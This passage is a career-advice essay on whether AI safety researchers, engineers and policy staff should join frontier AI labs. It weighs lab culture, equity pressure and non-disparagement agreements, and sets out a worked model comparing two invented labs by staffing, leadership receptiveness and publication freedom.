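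*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* argues in its footnotes that employees should expect, by default, to strengthen whatever their institution is already doing, but that their own work can have a larger effect in the opposite direction. In an invented example, two labs of 5,000 people do 100 and 75 units of harm a year. If every employee strengthened the company equally, joining would add 0.02 units at the worse lab and 0.015 at the better one. Safety work that prevented 0.05 units would outweigh either figure. If the person could prevent 0.01 units more at one lab than at the other, that would matter twice as much as the 0.005-unit difference between the companies. A marketing job has no good effect of its own to offset the default, so the choice depends almost entirely on the company's record.

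Apart from the consequences, Carlsmith also asks whether it can be wrong to work at a harmful institution even when one's own job does good. He says he has a reasonably strong intuition in favour of people he knows there. That intuition is weak support because it concerns people he knows, and he doesn't claim to have settled the question.

As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours advises that anyone trying to reduce catastrophic risk will probably do much better at a company that acknowledges the risks and has teams to address them. In 2024 it judged that OpenAI, Anthropic and, to some extent, DeepMind met this standard and that Meta did not. Acknowledging the risks has become a less useful test, since Meta now publishes a safety framework and Musk has warned about AI for years while running the lab with the fewest safety staff. Having teams to address the risks is still a useful test, but it conflicts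 with the case for joining a lab that has few safety staff. 80,000 Hours reduces this conflict by saying that a company's character matters most for roles whose value depends on the company's direction.

If safety-minded staff answered Bengio's call and left together, Anthropic would suffer badly because it has hired so many of them, while xAI, which has hardly any, would lose little. A walkout would therefore put the most pressure on the lab that already listens most to them and give the others a relative advantage. It could still be right if it frightened governments into acting, which is roughly what opponents of lab work hope for, but one person quitting quietly won't do that.

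### How does each workplace affect a person's judgement?

Carlsmith expected some pull on his views and wrote that people in general are "quite epistemically permeable". New hires at Anthropic find colleagues who already believe that AI could kill everyone. This agreement gives them no reason to be on guard, so they may absorb the company's other conclusions too. Zarkesh had doubts before leaving but recognised the extent of the motivated reasoning only afterwards, during hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. Zarkesh adds that people who think of themselves as altruists find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work might do harm.

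Bengio describes the same trap in his own career. Because he loved the work, he told himself for years that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find the fixes. He also quotes Coxon, who describes a nearly resigned atmosphere in which people accept the race and try to make their own part of it safe. Working with people who share the same fears can make those fears feel like a normal part of the job.

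Pay can also make it harder to leave. Labs pay partly in shares, often on terms that reward staying, at least for the first few years. 80,000 Hours reports that some people don't leave as soon as they think they should. Carlsmith notes that safety staff face a sharper conflict, because those who influence safety decisions can directly affect the trade-off between caution and the value of their own shares. He planned to keep his finances secure enough that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose value. A critic of his decision to join thought he should also have made sure that judging a model unsafe would never lose him a large sum. Since Anthropic's listing, its staff can see the price of their shares change daily.

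At a careless lab the pressure is more open. A manager may tell a safety employee to work on the product, and Ellen points out that the employee must then comply or be fired. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting during hiring that applicants for safety roles try out for other jobs. A lone employee may also start to doubt a danger that nobody else at work mentions. The guide considers a complete change of mind unlikely at companies that are at least somewhat concerned about risk, but this offers less reassurance about companies that aren't.

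It is hard to say which workplace does more damage. Daily disagreement wears people out, but they know it is happening, whereas they may not notice the effect of comfortable agreement until after they leave. A safety employee with no allies in the office will probably keep their friends outside it, as 80,000 Hours recommends. But they can't share confidential details with those friends, so they may have nobody to check their judgement with on the decisions that matter most.

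Writing down one's views before starting is an easy protection against both. Carlsmith had published many of his core beliefs about AI before he joined. Someone who hasn't published their views could send a friend a page on what would make them resign, and agree to reread it together every six months.

### What may employees say in public?

The harshest known terms on speech were those OpenAI abandoned in May 2024. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* traces them to at least 2017. They imposed a lifelong ban on criticizing the company, and the shares at stake were often worth millions of dollars. Those who signed also accepted unlimited personal liability for any harm they later did to the company's finances or reputation. They couldn't reveal that the agreement existed, so the public couldn't tell whether former employees were quiet because they were content or because they had signed.

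Anthropic's clauses, which it began removing the following month, were milder but also secret. A co-founder said that they had been the default in severance agreements and appeared in some employment contracts outside the United States, but that the company had never tied them to shares staff had already earned. People who refused to sign would have lost a severance payment rather than years of pay. The co-founder at first described some of the old agreements as "unclear" about whether people could mention them, and a former employee replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden it. Carlsmith, who was by then about to join the company, called the secret agreements bad and thought the co-founder's comment, which was later corrected, had been misleading.

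Defenders said, plausibly, that such clauses are common in start-ups' template contracts. But a company that justifies its existence by being candid about danger should have noticed them sooner. The episode suggests that a strong safety culture doesn't guarantee careful contracts, and that a candidate should read the terms at either kind of lab.

Speech during employment matters more, because that is when a person knows most. Under the terms Carlsmith settled before starting at Anthropic, the company has to approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI in general, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated. He also expects social pressure and lack of time to limit him, and would treat losing his public voice as a strong reason to leave.

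Carlsmith was a known writer whom Anthropic wanted, so a junior engineer shouldn't assume that any lab will offer the same. But asking has little downside, and the answer is informative. At OpenAI, permission to talk to evaluators is the most useful thing to get in writing, given the October dismissals. At a lab with hardly any safety staff, the candidate may be the first to ask, and would be negotiating without a precedent with a legal department that has no reason to be generous.

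These terms also affect whether joining is defensible at all. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares doesn't claim to know whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than the competition. He is sure only that anyone who does so has a greater duty to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. Carlsmith accepts much of this. He thinks the only viable justification for developing superintelligence now is that somebody else otherwise would, and he supports efforts to make sure that nobody does. An employee who relies on the same justification needs to be free to argue in public for ending the race, and should count a lab's refusal to allow it as a harm of joining that lab.

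## How would the comparison work out for a particular person?

Someone with two offers can put rough numbers on the choice. The numbers will be guesses, but writing them down shows which guesses the answer depends on. A simple estimate of one person's effect at one lab is:

Value = p × r × k/N + S − H

- p is the chance that this lab's systems decide the outcome.
- r is receptiveness, from 0 (leaders ignore safety staff) to 1 (leaders do everything they ask).
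- N is the number of safety staff already there.
- k is a constant that sets the scale and is the same at both labs.
- S is the value of the person's exportable research.
- H is the harm they do by joining.

S is separate from p and r because other labs can use a published method even if the lab that produced it falls behind or ignores it.

The figures below are invented, and neither lab is a real company.

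| | p | r | N | In-house effect, p × r × k/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A, likely to lead, with leaders who always listen | 0.3 | 1 | 200 | 0.0015k |
| Lab B, less likely to lead, with leaders who usually refuse | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20 | 0.002k |

Lab B comes out a third ahead. Each unit of work is 7.5 times less valuable there because its systems are less likely to matter and its leaders turn down most requests, but having a tenth as many safety staff more than makes up for this. The estimate assumes that B's leaders refuse six requests in ten, a receptiveness of 0.4. If they refused more than seven in ten, B would lose its lead.

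No outsider can measure receptiveness that precisely. Suppose the candidate's estimates of B's receptiveness and of the ratio between the two labs' p could each easily be off by a factor of two (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). Lab B would then have only about a 60% chance of being the better choice.

### Why divide by the number of staff?

Dividing by N assumes logarithmic returns, meaning each doubling of a team adds the same amount of good. Going from 10 people to 20 does as much good as going from 100 to 200. The whole team's work is then worth k × ln N, and one more person adds about k/N.

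The best-known argument for this comes from Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour*, an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It considers a field with many unrelated problems, some of which take a day to solve and others ten, a hundred or a thousand days. There are about as many problems of each size, and the hard ones are no more useful than the easy ones. Solving all the ten-day problems then takes ten times as much work as solving all the one-day problems, but does about the same amount of good. So each tenfold increase in effort does about as much good as the previous one, and the same is true of each doubling.

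This holds roughly whether people tackle the problems in the best order, start with the easiest, or know so little that they work on all of them at once. In the last case, returns can fall more slowly. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, doubling the effort already spent cut the value of the next unit of effort by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. A companion essay, *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), finds support for the pattern in drug approvals, quality of life and the history of research.

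Using this approximation for one lab's safety team is a stretch. Cotton-Barratt was writing about whole fields and all the effort spent on them so far, whereas N counts the people in a team today. He also warns that the approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field. A three-person team at a lab that has barely started on safety, roughly xAI's position by Olson's count, is near the beginning. With N = 3 and p = 0.1, such a lab would beat Lab A if its leaders accepted only one request in 22. That is hard to believe, and k/N isn't reliable for a team that small.

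In a more general version, the value of the next person falls as 1/N^η, where η (eta) measures how quickly returns diminish. Setting η to 1 gives k/N again. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows that this curve follows if the cost-effectiveness of available projects has a power-law distribution, with a few excellent projects and many poor ones. According to the post, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy used η = 0.375 for the charities GiveWell recommends, but treats grantmaking as logarithmic (η = 1) by default. In the worked example, Lab B is the better choice only if η is above about 0.875. At η = 0.375, Lab A is more than three times better.

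The right value for a safety team depends on its work. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt still leaned towards the logarithmic model for important research breakthroughs, but thought the power law might fit better where there are lots of mediocre projects to fund. A team with a very long list of moderately useful tests to write may be closer to that second case, which would favour the larger lab.

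Economists who study research treat two effects separately that k/N lumps together. A standard model in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, is

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is research effort and θ is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. At any one moment, the value of an extra researcher in this model falls as N^(λ−1), where N is the number of researchers. Lab B would therefore need λ below about 0.125, which would mean people working at the same time mostly duplicate each other's work. Over several years a positive β helps Lab B, because a large team has already used up more of the easy ideas.

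### What reverses the result?

The value of research that other labs can use easily outweighs Lab B's lead. Suppose a candidate's publishable work would be worth 0.01k at Lab B, five times their in-house effect there. If better colleagues and more chips made their research 10% better at Lab A, Lab A would score 0.0125k and Lab B 0.012k. When S is this large, small differences in research conditions matter more than staffing or receptiveness.

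A minimum team size can also reverse the result. If safety staff achieve nothing until there are 25 of them, the 21st person at Lab B adds nothing, and Lab A is clearly the better choice. Nobody knows where such a threshold would lie, and the experiment in which a committed quarter of a group changed a convention doesn't establish one for safety teams. A candidate can account for this uncertainty by multiplying Lab B's figure by the chance that its team is already big enough. Lab B is then the better choice only if that chance is above 75%.

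That calculation ignores the possibility that several people join at once. If five candidates took the Lab B team from 20 to 25, the whole team's work would start to count and would be worth 0.1 × 0.4 × k × ln 25, or about 0.13k. That is 17 times as much per recruit as joining Lab A. The result is this large mostly because of the extreme assumption that 20 people achieve nothing. Still, friends with offers from the same thinly staffed lab have good reason to talk before each of them turns it down.

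H can change which lab comes out ahead only if it differs between them, but all of H counts when comparing either lab with a job elsewhere. In these units, Bengio's position is that H is larger than everything else at every lab. Anyone who doesn't publish and puts H above 0.002k should turn down both offers.

### A researcher who publishes

For this person, the comparison depends almost entirely on S, which depends on what the company will release. Suppose their work would be worth 0.01k at either lab if all of it came out promptly. If Lab A releases 90% of it and Lab B releases 60%, A scores 0.0105k and B scores 0.008k. If the labs swapped publication rules, B would score 0.011k and A would score 0.0075k.

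Outsiders can easily misjudge how free a lab's researchers are to publish, because a long list of publications is weak evidence that the next paper will be published. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained why he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years of research on the security of machine-learning systems. He wrote that he had managed to publish only by forcing papers through regardless of the rules, which outsiders might not have realized, and that approval had become considerably harder to get.

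Before joining Anthropic, Carlini spent more than twenty hours talking to people there, from co-founders to junior researchers. They consistently told him that the company publishes safety research and keeps private what it learns about training better models. He admitted that he had received special treatment, and he didn't know whether anyone else could get the same assurances.

Publication rules can also differ between teams at the same company. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, which a researcher wrote in January 2025 before joining a lab's safety team, reported that Anthropic's interpretability team (which studies how models work internally) generally didn't collaborate with outsiders or discuss unpublished work. Anthropic's alignment science team and DeepMind's interpretability team were more open. These details have probably changed, but a researcher should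 still get a figure for S from the team making the offer.

According to the same post, most junior hires are likely to speed up an existing line of research instead of starting their own, and most promising ideas in AI safety began outside the labs, as AI control did at Redwood Research. A researcher with an unusual idea may therefore have a higher S and a smaller H at a nonprofit or university. This is less true of someone whose experiments need the newest models or many chips. One commenter said that lab infrastructure allows bigger experiments but makes small ones harder to run.

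### An engineer who puts safeguards into practice

Little of this person's work leaves the building, so S is close to zero and the result depends on r and N.

The right N is the number of people doing the same job, because a lab can be short of safety staff overall and still have enough people on the problem a candidate knows how to solve. Suppose ten of Lab A's 200 safety staff build monitoring for the company's own AI agents, and five of Lab B's 20 do. With the same values of p and r as before, and a smaller k for this job, the next monitoring engineer is worth 0.03k at Lab A and 0.008k at Lab B. The engineer would be worth more at Lab B only if it had a single person on monitoring.

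The right r also depends on the safeguard, because a separate monitor disturbs other teams far less than a change to training does. If Lab B's r is 0.6 for monitors and 0.1 for training changes, and N is again 20 and 200, someone who builds monitors does twice as much good at Lab B as at Lab A, while someone who wants to change the training does a third as much.

An engineer can estimate r by asking how many of the team's recent proposals are now running, but even an honest answer gives only a rough estimate. A lab that accepts 30% of proposals in the long run will accept four or more out of ten about 35% of the time, so a record of four in ten can't show that Lab B's r is above the 0.3 it needs. The record also makes the lab look better than it is, because experienced staff stop proposing things they expect it to reject.

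### A senior policy hire with access to executives

k/N measures the value of one more pair of hands, and this person's main contribution is different. An adviser whom executives trust can raise r for everybody else's work, and that gain is worth p × (the rise in r) × k × ln N.

Raising r from 0.4 to 0.45 at Lab B is worth about 0.015k, more than seven times what an ordinary hire adds there. Even a one-in-ten chance of doing so is worth as much as an ordinary job at Lab A. An adviser could add nothing at Lab A as described, because its leaders already do everything safety staff ask, but no real lab is like that. If Lab A's r were 0.8, raising it to 0.85 would be worth about 0.08k, five times as much as the same rise at Lab B, because Lab A has more safety work to put into practice and a better chance of mattering. To match that, the adviser would have to raise Lab B's r from 0.4 to about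 0.67.

So a policy hire should prefer the careless lab only if its leaders are much easier to persuade than the careful lab's. That is possible if nobody has made the argument to them properly, but unlikely if they have heard it often and disagree.

Trying to influence a lab can also backfire. 80,000 Hours warns that someone who argues badly for caution can make caution look unconvincing, and thinks criticism carries far more weight from a high performer. If an adviser annoys the chief executive and r falls by 0.05, the team loses as much as it would have gained from a good adviser.

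Policy staff are also more likely than engineers to want a government job later. In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, Xu worried that after an AI disaster short of extinction, lab staff might look "corrupted" to the public, as someone might who had worked at an oil company to cut its emissions. There was little sign of this in 2024. Repliers pointed to Paul Christiano, who went from OpenAI to a nonprofit and then to a senior post at the US AI Safety Institute, and to Geoffrey Irving, who worked at three labs before becoming chief scientist at the British institute. But Xu's warning was about what might happen after a disaster, so these careers don't show whether the warning was right. 80,000 Hours adds that governments and independent evaluators may worry most about people who still own shares in a lab.

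### What to ask before accepting

The best questions ask about events, since an interviewer can describe a company's values sincerely and still be wrong about how it behaves.

| Question | Helps to estimate | An answer that counts against the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Who can overrule the team, and when did they last do it? | r | One executive can, and there is no appeal |
| What computing power did the team ask for last year, and what did it get? | r, S | A promise about next year |
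| What has the team stopped, delayed or changed in the past year? | r | No example, from a team that has existed that long |
| How many people already do this job? | N | Several, all waiting for the same approval |
| Which papers did the company hold back, and how long did the last approval take? | S | Nobody on the team knows |
| Why did the last two or three members leave, and will they talk to candidates? | r, H | The manager won't give any names |
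| May staff talk to outside evaluators, or argue publicly for a slowdown? | S, H | Yes, but not in writing |
| Can the company move a safety hire to product work? | all of them | It has done so recently |
| What happens to shares and the right to speak after leaving? | H | Terms that a candidate can't see before signing |

The question about computing power covers last year because promised chips may never arrive, as reportedly happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team. Benton's post about leaving Anthropic lists things the public should demand from AI companies, including reports of safety incidents and near-misses and independent checks on whether the companies follow their own frameworks. A candidate can also ask which of these the company already does without a law requiring it.

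It helps to ask a manager, a junior member of the team and someone who has left the same question. If all three describe the same delayed launch, the delay probably happened for the reasons they give. If only the manager remembers it, the team may have had little to do with the delay.

Some answers should change the choice on their own. If the team at Lab B can't name one change it made in a year, its r is nearer 0.1 than 0.4. The in-house effect there is then 0.0005k, a third of Lab A's, and only a much better S could justify choosing Lab B. If Lab A already has dozens of people on the candidate's problem and Lab B has only one or two, that should favor Lab B. So should Lab A's refusal to let the candidate publish, if publishing is most of what they would do. Vague answers about pay or perks shouldn't change anything, unless the terms would make it hard to leave.

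When the scores are within a factor of two of each other, the estimate can't rank the labs. The candidate would then do better to choose by the manager and the work, or by how easily they could undo the decision. Carlini used the last of these. He had also considered starting a security nonprofit or becoming a professor, but he would have had to commit to either for two or three years to avoid wasting donors' money or other people's time. He could leave Anthropic after two months if it went badly, without wasting anyone else's money or time.

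### When to reconsider

Carlini joined Anthropic for one year and planned to review his priorities at the end of it. He also said he would rethink completely if he found that human-level AI looked possible in the next two or three years. Choosing the date and the trigger before starting is sensible for anyone, because a review is easy to postpone when the next batch of shares is due in a month. 80,000 Hours also advises staff to keep enough savings to be able to quit.

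By then the employee can replace the guesses with things they have seen. At Lab B, any of these would make the in-house effect smaller than Lab A's:

- The safety team has grown from 20 to more than 26 people and r hasn't changed.
- The lab has fallen far enough behind that p is below 0.075.
- The company has put fewer than three in ten of the team's proposals into practice.

None of these is a reason to resign immediately. An employee who knows the company's systems is more useful there than a new hire, so the lab can get somewhat worse before it makes sense to move. If the team has tripled in size, the employee may have helped recruit it, and can leave the work to capable colleagues.

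At Lab A, r is the most likely to change. The lab would lose its main advantage if its leaders started overruling safety staff they used to follow. With 200 people already there, an r of 0.5 would cut the next hire's in-house effect to 0.00075k.

A job outside the lab may also become more valuable while the job inside stays the same. Benton moved from Anthropic to METR partly because he doubted that the political will to restrain AI would appear while outsiders couldn't see the frontier, and a lab employee can do little to show it to them. An employee who comes to agree with him has reason to compare their job with the best outside one again, even if the lab is as good on every measure as when they joined.
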